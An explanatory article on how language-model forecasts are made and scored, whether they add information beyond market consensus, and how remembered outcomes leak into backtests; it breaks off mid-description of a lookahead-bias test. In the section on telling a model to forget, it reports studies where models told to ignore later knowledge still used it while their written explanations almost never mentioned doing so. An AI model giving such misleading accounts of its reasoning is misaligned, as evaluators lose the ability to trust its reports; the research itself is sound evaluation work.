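# Do AI forecasts show foresight or repeat the consensus?

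## How AI forecasts are made and scored

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since 2023, researchers and companies have used these models to forecast events by giving them questions about the future and taking probabilities from their answers. The questions concern elections, wars, court rulings, product launches and economic figures, and many come from websites where people already forecast them. Specialists call this judgmental forecasting because it involves weighing news, history and general knowledge. Statistical forecasting is an older, separate method that fits a mathematical model to a series of past numbers.

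The best AI systems now score about as well as the best human forecasters. How much foresight this implies depends on what information the model had and what the scoring rewards.

### From a question to a probability

Forecasting questions follow a set form. A typical one in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1, 2023. Forecasters read in a background paragraph that the company had its licence and had called off a first attempt because of a frozen valve. Under the resolution criterion, the answer would be yes if the rocket left the pad intact and under its own power before the deadline. The question also had set opening and closing dates. It resolved to yes on April 20.

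To get a forecast, a programmer pastes all this into a prompt, the text that the model will continue. Metaculus, a forecasting website that also runs contests for AI systems, publishes the prompt for its own bots. It tells the model that it is a professional forecaster in a job interview and supplies the question, the criteria, a summary of recent news and the date. Before giving a number, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in no and one that ends in yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. The last line of the answer has to read "Probability: ZZ%", and a few lines of code can extract the number, which is the forecast.

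Some prompts call for only a probability. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this zero-shot prompting and compares it with a "scratchpad" prompt, which lists reasoning steps for the model to write out before it gives its forecast. In both cases the model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may yield 55% on one run and 70% on the next.

### What the model has to go on

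*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines forecasting as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the event happens and I is the information available before the forecast. For a language model, this information consists of what it learned in training and what the prompt or a search supplies.

A model's knowledge from training stops at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which has a stated cutoff of May 31, 2024, but warns that any single date is a simplification. Karger and colleagues are more doubtful, because developers usually estimate the cutoff from the dates of the training texts, the estimate can be wrong, and later rounds of training can add newer facts. The cutoff lets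 researchers test a model on past events. If a model's knowledge ends in May, it can still be tested on a question that opened in June and resolved in August. Halawi and colleagues built their test set this way, from 914 questions that opened on or after June 1, 2023.

In a closed-book forecast, the model has only its training and the question, with no search, news or market price. The question's background paragraph can still include news from after the training cutoff, as with the frozen valve.

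In the search-based system that Halawi and colleagues built, a model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. News services return articles from before the simulated date of the forecast. A cheaper model grades each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, then summarises the ones that pass. The summaries go into the prompt, and the system combines several answers with a trimmed mean, which gives less weight to extreme answers.

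Many newer systems are agentic, meaning that the model chooses each search based on the results of the last one. Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater tested their own system, which runs ten such agents on each question. A supervising model looks for points of disagreement among the ten and runs further searches to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average of the ten forecasts only when it reports high confidence in the change. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, the bot that won the spring 2026 Metaculus contest, follows the same broad plan, running several news and research services in parallel and combining the forecasts from repeated runs.

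### Scoring a probability

One outcome rarely proves a probability right or wrong. An event given a 70% chance may fail to happen even if the forecaster made no mistake, so scores are informative only over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of (f − o)² across questions, where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

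The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the true probability of an event is p. A forecaster who reports f can expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest estimate. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The second term remains however good the forecaster is. It is largest for events with a probability near 50%, so a set of close calls produces worse scores than a set of near-certainties, and Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable.

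The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is zero, and all others are negative. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 95% and 99% have similar Brier scores, 0.90 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are −3.00 and −4.61, and a forecast of 100% scores minus infinity. Metaculus ranks its contestants by peer scores, which are essentially differences between one forecaster's logarithmic score and those of the others.

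Calibration measures only how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If 40% of questions resolve to yes, someone who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events will happen.

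Language models tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues describe models giving forecasts of about 60% when they should give 85%, and they suspect the cause is the stage of training that rewards answers people rate highly. They correct for this with Platt scaling, multiplying the log-odds of a forecast f, ln(f/(1 − f)), by the square root of 3. This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%.

Their tests roughly measured how much each part of such a system helps. On a set of ForecastBench questions from 2024, agentic search improved the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140. Averaging the forecasts from ten runs also gave a score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single run. Averaging helps because of how Brier scores are calculated. If one run forecasts 100% and another 0%, their scores average 0.5, but their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Platt scaling then improved the score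 from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about 70% of the gain from search, without adding any information about the events.

Search can matter far more than this when the questions depend on recent news. In August 2025 the same team ran its system on prediction markets that were still open. On the 64 that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The score without search is worse than the system would have gotten by answering 50% to every question.

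### Reading a market price as a forecast

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as one dollar, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a contract trades at 67 cents, observers read the price as a 67% probability. A trader who believes the probability is 80% expects the contract to pay 80 cents on average, so they buy it, which pushes the price up. Traders who think 67% is too high sell, which pushes it down. The price is only an approximate measure of probability, because trading has costs and ties up money.

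Prediction market prices can reflect news within hours. Alur and colleagues follow a market on whether xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of 2025. On June 27, Elon Musk announced that the model would be released just after July 4, and the price jumped to between 95 and 99 cents on the dollar.

Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, but Metaculus users don't trade. They submit probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast. Researchers often call both market prices and community forecasts "market forecasts", and both serve as a consensus to compare a model against.

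Such a consensus is also easy to copy. If three questions have market prices of 80, 30 and 60 cents, one forecaster can copy those numbers from the market's web page. Another who never sees the prices can reach the same numbers from records showing that, in comparable conditions, the central bank cut rates eight times in ten, the union carried out three in ten strike threats, and six in ten launches left on schedule.

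| Question | Market price | Copier | Reasoner | Outcome | Brier score of each | Logarithmic score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | 80% | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Will the dockers strike before May? | 30% | 30% | 30% | No | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| Will the rocket launch by Friday? | 60% | 60% | 60% | No | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| Average | | | | | 0.163 | −0.50 |

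The two scores are identical, and would stay identical over three thousand questions, because both scoring rules use only the probability and the outcome. The forecasters would give different probabilities on a question that no market covers, or on one where the market price was out of date.

### The main contests

Superforecasters, a term from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Their forecasts are the human standard on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks the institute issues a new set of questions whose answers are not yet known. By October 2025 each round had 250 "market" questions, from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and 250 "dataset" questions, which software generates from public statistics. The two halves count equally (Bastani, Kučinskas and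 Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). The test has two leaderboards. Baseline is for models without tools or market prices, while Tournament allows any method and supplies a market price, usually about ten days old.

Karger and colleagues score a market question that is still open against the market's latest forecast, reasoning that prices get closer to the truth as the deadline nears. Until the outcome is known, agreement with the market therefore counts as accuracy. The organisers also adjust Brier scores for question difficulty, since models that enter in different years face different questions. Epoch AI, a research group, shows the results as a Brier Index from 0% to 100%, where higher is better and an uninformed guess scores 50%.

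The Metaculus tournaments test complete systems. Developers enter bots for a prize pool of about $50,000 a season, and Metaculus forbids human involvement once a bot is running. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Some questions asked for a range of numbers or a choice among several answers. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

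### From 2023 to 2026

The first results were poor. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023. Over 23 yes-or-no questions, its Brier score was 0.20, worse than the 0.07 for the median human forecast on the same days. With so few questions, Schoenegger and Park could not distinguish GPT-4's accuracy from that of always answering 50%. Including the crowd's forecast in the prompt for some questions did not significantly improve accuracy.

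A few months later Halawi and colleagues tested 14 models closed-book. Most scored near 0.25 or worse, and the best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. Their full system with search scored 0.179, and the human crowd scored 0.149. In the first round of ForecastBench, in 2024, the median superforecast scored 0.096. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with market prices in its prompt. The median of the public's forecasts on each question scored about the same, at 0.121. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported scores of 0.101 for the leading model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. If past progress continued linearly, the best models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

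The claim of parity came sooner, in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, a weakness the institute acknowledges. The Metaculus contests use current human forecasts, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that by the summer season the gap between AI and humans there had also become too small to distinguish from chance. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier judgment that language models could not compete with the best people, though by then de Neufville was working with an AI forecasting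 company. In November the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that specialised systems are about six months ahead of general models such as ChatGPT.

Someone who already has the market price, the survey average or the prevailing expert view needs to know whether the AI forecast contains any information that the consensus lacks. Matching the consensus score doesn't show this, because a forecaster that copies the consensus can score the same as one that reasons through the question.

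## What separates foresight from repeating a consensus

An accurate forecast can come from four sources. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, and the bank does. The result may have been in the model's training data or search results, in which case the model didn't predict it. The model may have repeated what economists and newspapers in its training data expected, which is absorbed consensus. It may have repeated a market price of 90 cents from its prompt or a web page, which is copied consensus. Or its forecast may contain an independent signal, meaning information that helps predict the outcome and is missing from the consensus used for comparison.

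The main difference between consensus absorbed in training and consensus copied from a market price is how current it is. Training data stops at the knowledge cutoff, so if inflation jumps in February, a model that relies on last year's commentary will still forecast a rate cut, while the market price will already have moved. Researchers can prevent copying by hiding the price, but they can't easily remove what a model absorbed in training. A forecast can also combine sources, for example by starting from the price and adding five points because of a speech that traders missed.

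Whether a signal counts as independent depends on the date of the consensus it is compared with. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared two prices for 3,175 resolved market questions on ForecastBench. The ten-day-old price that the benchmark shows to forecasters had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the day forecasts were due scored 0.0767 (lower is better). A system that looked up the newer price would seem to add information to the older one without having worked out anything about the events.

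### Four test cases

A forecaster that submits a prediction market's current price as its own forecast is repeating the consensus. Even if that forecast scores well, it adds no information for someone who has already seen the price.

A well-read forecaster can combine public facts in a way that traders have not. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a month of real-money trading on Kalshi, an American prediction market, using probabilities from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One contract paid out if the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve stood above 415 million barrels on April 1, 2026. The reserve had held at 415.44 million for weeks, but on March 11 the Department of Energy announced an emergency release of 172 million. Traders expected the level to fall, and the model initially put the chance of it staying above 415 million at about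 13%.

On March 30 the model reversed its forecast after connecting two public facts. The department had awarded the first contracts only on Friday, March 27, and the official weekly report measures the stock at 7 a.m. on Fridays, so any oil shipped later that day would be missing from the next report. The trading program bought at 12 cents, a price that did not reflect the two facts together. A day later the report showed 415.44 million barrels, and the price rose to 87 cents. The insight was more about how the contract would settle than about what would happen to the oil. Gu and colleagues picked the case as an illustration, so it shows that such signals exist but not how common they are.

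A lucky contrarian also departs from the price and is right, but for no good reason. On a single question, you can't tell this forecaster from the synthesiser by the result. Large departures usually fail. Gu and colleagues sorted 12 models into three groups. When a model's probability was at least 50 points from the price, the model's side won between 3% and 34% of the time, depending on the group and the size of the gap.

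Bets with a low win rate can still reflect some information, because a bet that costs 5 cents, pays $1 and wins one time in ten doubles the money on average. The two most cautious models won only 10.5% of their bets at gaps of 70 to 90 points and still nearly tripled their stakes. But they made so few of these bets that a handful of lucky wins could explain the profit.

Luck can also decide a whole contest when many questions depend on one event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions about American politics in 2025, asked before the 2024 election. In the extreme case, every answer depends on who wins, and each candidate has an even chance. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who treats a single candidate's victory as certain scores either 0 or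 1. That averages 0.5, which is twice as bad, but this forecaster still wins half the time. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to structuring answers to maximise the chance of winning. When many systems compete, the top one may rank first because of a similar gamble.

In the last case, a forecaster reaches the consensus independently. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compares AI agents with the market price taken about a minute before the agents' information cutoff. Without search, every model scored below the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points on the Brier Index. With full search, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. The paper's explanation is that search lets the agents gather the same public information that traders used. This is plausible, but an agent that searches freely may also find the market odds or an article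 that quotes them.

An agent could reach the market's number by reasoning about the event, without seeing the price, and still add no information, because the price already reflected everything it found. "Foresight" can therefore mean either the ability to work out what is likely or the ability to add to what others already know. A user who already has the price would gain no more from this agent's forecast than from one copied from the market.

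### The echo argument

The suspicion that AI forecasters only repeat others can be set out as an argument:

1. The AI's forecasts resemble the consensus.
2. The consensus was available to the AI, through training, the prompt or search.
3. Copying the consensus would be enough to earn the AI's score.
4. Therefore the score is no evidence that the AI reasoned about the events.

Paleka and colleagues call the problem piggybacking and say that claims of matching human performance may be circular. They give the example of a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets, since May 2023. Good Judgment makes the same criticism of ForecastBench, citing one model whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

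The third premise holds only where there is a consensus to copy. ForecastBench's dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines will record more riots than usual over a given month, don't come from a market. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for these questions. The echo argument is weak against these results. But the institute considers dataset questions less demanding, at least for a machine, because a forecaster can do well on them by looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before.

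Even if all three premises hold, the argument does not prove that the AI copied. If a copier and a reasoner would be equally likely to earn the score, the score gives no reason to favor either explanation. It is still evidence against a third possibility, that the forecaster is bad.

The main objection is that two good forecasters will agree because both are tracking the truth. A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two forecasters who never communicate each report the best estimate that the public evidence supports, plus a random error of their own. If the best estimates vary across questions with variance V, and each forecaster's errors have variance N, the correlation between their forecasts is

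V / (V + N).

The correlation is 0.91 when N is a tenth of V and 0.99 when N is a hundredth of V, so forecasters who improve independently will look more and more alike. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) cites work by Jeddi and colleagues in which language models correlated more with the human consensus as they got better. Either better copying or better reasoning would produce this trend.

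The objection is weaker when forecasts match exactly. Two people who study the same evidence may both arrive at roughly 60%, but they will seldom match to the percentage point on question after question.

### Shared errors and altered evidence

Shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, since two models can both be right independently, but shared errors can also arise without copying. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Averaged over all pairs of models, the correlation between their errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. The paper lists three possible causes, none of which requires one model to see another's answers: similar training text, features of the questions themselves and mistakes in the answer key. An audit found that mistakes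 in the answer key were unlikely to be the main cause.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two had no publicly stated connection. Training on similar text may not be enough to explain such close agreement, but the figure doesn't show what else might.

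An error shared by a model and the market is the strongest sign of copying when public evidence would not have led anyone to make it. If every poll overstates a candidate's support, the market and a careful model will both be wrong even if the model copied nothing. A mispriced Kalshi market on Dallas rainfall in January 2026 offers a clearer test. Gu and colleagues report that the contract for more than two inches that month was priced at 98 cents, or a 98% chance, when weather records showed 0.48 inches so far and forecasts added less than an inch. The contract for more than three inches was priced even higher, although rainfall can't be more likely to exceed three inches than two. Gemini 3 gave two inches a 22% chance, and the total did fall short. A model that answered 98% would almost certainly have taken the number from the market, because nothing in the weather reports supported it.

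Researchers can test whether a model copies the consensus by changing one piece of evidence and holding the rest fixed. If the model only copies the market price, its forecast will drop to 30% when they replace a real price of 60% with a false one of 30%, and it won't move when they change only the news.

Another of the Kalshi contracts happened to resemble the second experiment. It asked whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25, 2026. An order was in the news, and through eight forecasts the model agreed with the market at about 77%. On April 22 the model wrote in its explanation that the president had signed this order on April 18, a day too early to count. Its forecast fell to 31% while the contract still cost 66 cents, a drop that a forecaster only following the price could not have made. The president signed no orders that week.

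A price is evidence, so a sensible forecaster who sees it fall will usually move some way towards it. Partial movement shows that the forecaster used the price, but not what else went into the forecast. Changing the price also can't detect consensus the forecaster had already absorbed, because that would be the same in both versions of the test.

### What unknown outcomes rule out

When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the 2025 update of ForecastBench, Bastani and colleagues argued that accurate predictions are a sign of genuine capability rather than of leakage or memorisation, because "future outcomes cannot exist in any training dataset". Epoch AI likewise describes the benchmark as having no risk of contamination from training data.

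If nobody knows the answer when a model submits its forecast, the model can't be repeating an outcome it has read about. But it may have read opinions about the event, which people often publish long before it happens. Karger and colleagues reproduce a ForecastBench question about whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. The question opened on Metaculus in November 2018. A model trained in 2024 could not have learned the answer, but it could have read five years of other people's forecasts and many articles about the fungus that threatens the crop.

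In the same post, Bastani and colleagues describe repeating the prices in a prompt as a "shortcut" that reveals little about a model's abilities. For market questions, they put more trust in tests without prices, where the best scores were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year. But newer models usually have later knowledge cutoffs as well as better reasoning, so they may have absorbed more recent opinion. When outcomes are unknown and prices are hidden, a good score has two main explanations: absorbed consensus and the model's own assessment of the evidence.

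### Does using a consensus disqualify a forecaster?

The superforecasters on ForecastBench also saw market prices. In 2024 Karger and colleagues recruited 39 of them for nine days and assigned each 20 random questions. In the general public's version of the survey, a question about politicians who blame an election defeat on a faked video came with the line "Last recorded value: 29.0%" and a note that this was the community prediction. The superforecasters' survey began in a similar way. According to Dominus, all 90 market questions in the human set came with such a value, and the forecasters used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another described moving their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd.

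About halfway through, the organisers also let the human participants read and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons, although Good Judgment describes the human scores as the work of individuals "working largely alone". A rule excluding any forecaster who saw a consensus would therefore exclude the human forecasters used as the standard, as well as the AI systems.

Paleka and colleagues accept that people also see the crowd's forecast, but argue that people, unlike models, have an incentive to beat it. This difference is small on ForecastBench, because the superforecasters received $1,000 each plus bonuses for accuracy, and copying an accurate market price would have helped them earn those bonuses.

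It is better to judge both humans and machines by whether they improve on the market price they were given. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, Dominus gives the superforecasters' median forecast a Brier score of 0.083, better than the market's 0.100 on the due date, even though that market price was about ten days newer than the one they had seen. Vaticinus Research, which builds forecasting systems, also found that the superforecasters added information to the price. Both results rest on a single round with few questions, but they show that people can start from a consensus and improve on it.

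Aggregation can be a skill in its own right, because it takes judgement to decide which reports are reliable, which are out of date and which merely repeat one another. A market price aggregates what many traders believe, and people still take it seriously. The highest-ranked AI system on ForecastBench in July 2026, from the company Cassi AI, also works by aggregation. Like the earlier system of Halawi and colleagues, it searches for news, filters the results and combines several forecasts.

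The market price can be one of those reports. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether company executives would use particular words in calls with investors. Models produced better-calibrated forecasts when their prompts presented the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, especially when that probability was moderate. Combining those forecasts with the market price improved the predictions further.

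Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* describes a patient who asks a doctor for a second opinion. The patient may ask the doctor to set aside the first diagnosis and judge from the symptoms and test results alone, even if the doctor's overall belief would take the colleague's view into account. Both answers are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. Similarly, an AI should use the market price when someone wants the single best probability, but a forecast meant to check that price needs to be made without it.

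Mistaking a repeated consensus for foresight leads to false confidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's credibility, however many of them there are, and the same goes for people who pass on a rumour uncritically. Once we know what one person believes, a second person's agreement adds support for a claim only if the second person would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. An AI that always repeats the market fails this condition, so its 70% forecast is no reason to trust the market's 70% price.

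Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind Goldman's examples does not hold in general. It can fail when the copier is good at choosing whom to copy. If a model usually repeats the more accurate of two conflicting market forecasts, its agreement with one of them is evidence for that forecast, even though the model copied the number.

Independence also matters for the group. Dellsén argues that agreement among experts is a more reliable guide to the truth when they have formed their views autonomously. *Value of independence between experts*, a later paper, attributes the benefit to a wider range of critical viewpoints, which makes a group less likely to accept a mistaken hypothesis. On either account, agreement among ten language models with similar training and similar errors is less reliable than agreement among ten independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*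 (2026) cites research in which seeing other people's predictions made opinions less diverse and the group less accurate. Prediction markets could suffer too if most traders relied on an AI that copied the price, because little new information would reach the market.

The case for independent judgement is strongest when the consensus is wrong. Good Judgment reports that after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a *Financial Times* finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures on the Fed's rate decisions in 2024–2025. An AI system that the newspaper tested on Fed decisions did no better than the market, and for one meeting, according to its own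 explanation, it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

Good Judgment has a commercial stake in the comparison, and one of its examples is weak evidence. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut, but the superforecasters' Brier score was better by less than 0.01, and rounding the market's number up to 100% would have scored equally well. The company also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers will move whenever the market moves. That may be true of the system in the newspaper's test, but the executive order contract shows that it isn't true of every model with access to a price. Beating the market is probably easier on an obscure Kalshi contract than on Fed decisions, which many professionals follow closely.

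Many decisions concern events that no market covers, such as whether a particular supplier will fail or a local ceasefire will hold. A model that only copies market prices is useless there, and one that combines available information has only scattered evidence to work with. ForecastBench tests this situation poorly because its market questions all have crowd forecasts and its dataset questions follow fixed templates. Good Judgment says its clients bring it new geopolitical situations and problems with little data, and that on a small sample of such work it has not found language models equal to superforecasters.

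## Outcomes remembered from training data

A model that remembers how an event turned out will beat any market price from before the event. Suppose traders gave a merger a 60% chance, the merger went through, and a model trained on later news forecasts 98%. In a statistical test of what the model adds to the price, the 98% would count as new information because it helps predict the outcome beyond what the price does. Memory would therefore look like an independent signal, so researchers have to rule out outcome leakage before they compare a model with any consensus.

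The risk that a model will remember outcomes arises mainly in backtests, where it forecasts events that have already happened. Live contests avoid this risk, but their results can take months or years to arrive. Researchers still use backtests because they give a score the same day.

### How outcomes leak in

The usual safeguard is to ask only about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues show that the stated date may not be reliable. An August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gives its cutoff as October 2023 and normally responds that it has no information about later events. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model answered that Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in San Francisco on November 15, a meeting that officials announced only on November 8. The answer may have come from later training data, but the model could also have guessed the day, since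 the press was already discussing a November visit in October. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

After the main training, developers also adjust models using people's preferences between answers, and those people know what has happened since the cutoff. The standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation can also include later news. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude chatbot, whose cutoff was November 2024, reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

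Search can leak many more outcomes than training data does. Many backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, setting it to the day each question opened and collecting about 100 pages per question. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with major information from after that date, and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

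In one of their examples, a question about North Korean missile launches, the filter let through a database first published in 2017 that its owners had updated until 2023. It also let through an old article whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war also reveals the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

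El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions from 2025 that had at least one page revealing the answer and gave the pages to an OpenAI model whose training ended before the questions opened. When the model saw only pages that didn't leak the answer, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as without search. The score improved to 0.108 when it saw pages that gave away the answer or strongly pointed to it. A researcher who saw only the second score would have credited the model with excellent forecasting.

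Stricter filtering reduces leaks but does not eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026), which describes a backtesting system, reports that 1.37% of 10,000 search results that passed its filter still stated a fact from after the cutoff. At that rate, a forecaster who reads 50 results will see about 0.7 such results on average, although many may have nothing to do with the question. The order of results can also leak information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked prominently, even though few people outside the field had reason to look for it before the pandemic.

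The last route is the choice of questions, which can give away the answer even without leaked text. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If the same question appears in a backtest in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not yet be known. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be in a set of questions resolved by January 2024 only if the war has already started, so the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the test questions used by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another dataset.

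Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because the question itself can give away the answer. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

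### Telling a model to forget

Recent models have recent training cutoffs, so few questions have resolved late enough to keep their outcomes out of the training data. Some researchers have tried to get around this by telling the model to ignore information from after a chosen date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, which instructs the model to assume that its memory ends on December 31 of a given year and that it never learned anything later, even facts that now seem obvious.

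In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such instructions work. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, so every model could have learned the answers. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so none could have. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the models had done so, they would have been about equally accurate on both sets.

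Without an instruction to ignore what they remembered, the models did far better on older questions than on newer ones. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap overall, 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events such as elections are harder for the models to ignore than company figures.

Li and colleagues checked whether the newer questions were harder by scoring the forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, a difference of 0.011, while the models' remaining gap averaged at least 0.064. A second check used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before one DeepSeek model's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two were about equally good on questions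 that neither could have seen.

Models trained to reason at length were worse at ignoring what they knew. Their gap was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other models, and it widened to 0.097 when they were asked for written reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards both correct answers and explanations that appear to follow instructions. But the test had only three reasoning models, including flagship systems such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may simply remember more than the small models in the other group. Reading the explanations would not have exposed the problem, since 98.8% of those from reasoning models did not mention later events.

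Some forecasts clearly relied on outcomes in the training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a country would join NATO in 2023, citing the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification of the accession. A similar question, whose outcome could not have been in its training data, was whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025. The model calculated a rate of about one signature a month and gave a probability of 67%, but no country signed.

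Another test for remembered outcomes doesn't need questions from after the training cutoff. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) give a model some economic figures and ask it to forecast the US interest rate a year later. One prompt sets the date as May 15, 2005 and tells the model to use no knowledge from after May 15, 2002, apart from the figures supplied. A second prompt is identical except that it sets today's date long after the model's release. A model that followed this instruction would use no memory of either period, so its two forecasts should be similar. None of the tested models gave similar forecasts for the two dates.

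Their second test moves the ban forward to the date of the forecast, which introduces another distortion. Even a model that doesn't remember the outcome may have been trained on much writing about the economy of 2005, including speeches and policy details missing from the prompt. It won't have that background when it forecasts next year, so a backtest can overstate how well it will perform in use.

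### Measuring what a model remembers

Instead of trying to suppress memory, researchers can measure it and see whether forecasts are better where memory is stronger. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test of this kind. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with a cutoff of December 2023, and 91,357 news headlines about American companies from 2012 to 2023. It works as follows:

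1. The model reads a headline and judges whether the news is good, neutral or bad for the share price. Gao and colleagues code this forecast, F, as 1, 0 or −1.
2. In a separate prompt, the model gets only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the next trading day. It has to answer whether the share price went up or down that day, or "unknown" if it does not recall.
3. Before the model produces its answer, it assigns a probability to each possible word. The probabilities of "up" and "down" are added together to give the lookahead propensity, L. A value near 1 means that the model commits to an answer without having seen any news, and a value near 0 means that it abstains.
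4. A regression then estimates how the next day's return, r, depends on the forecast, the propensity and the two multiplied together:

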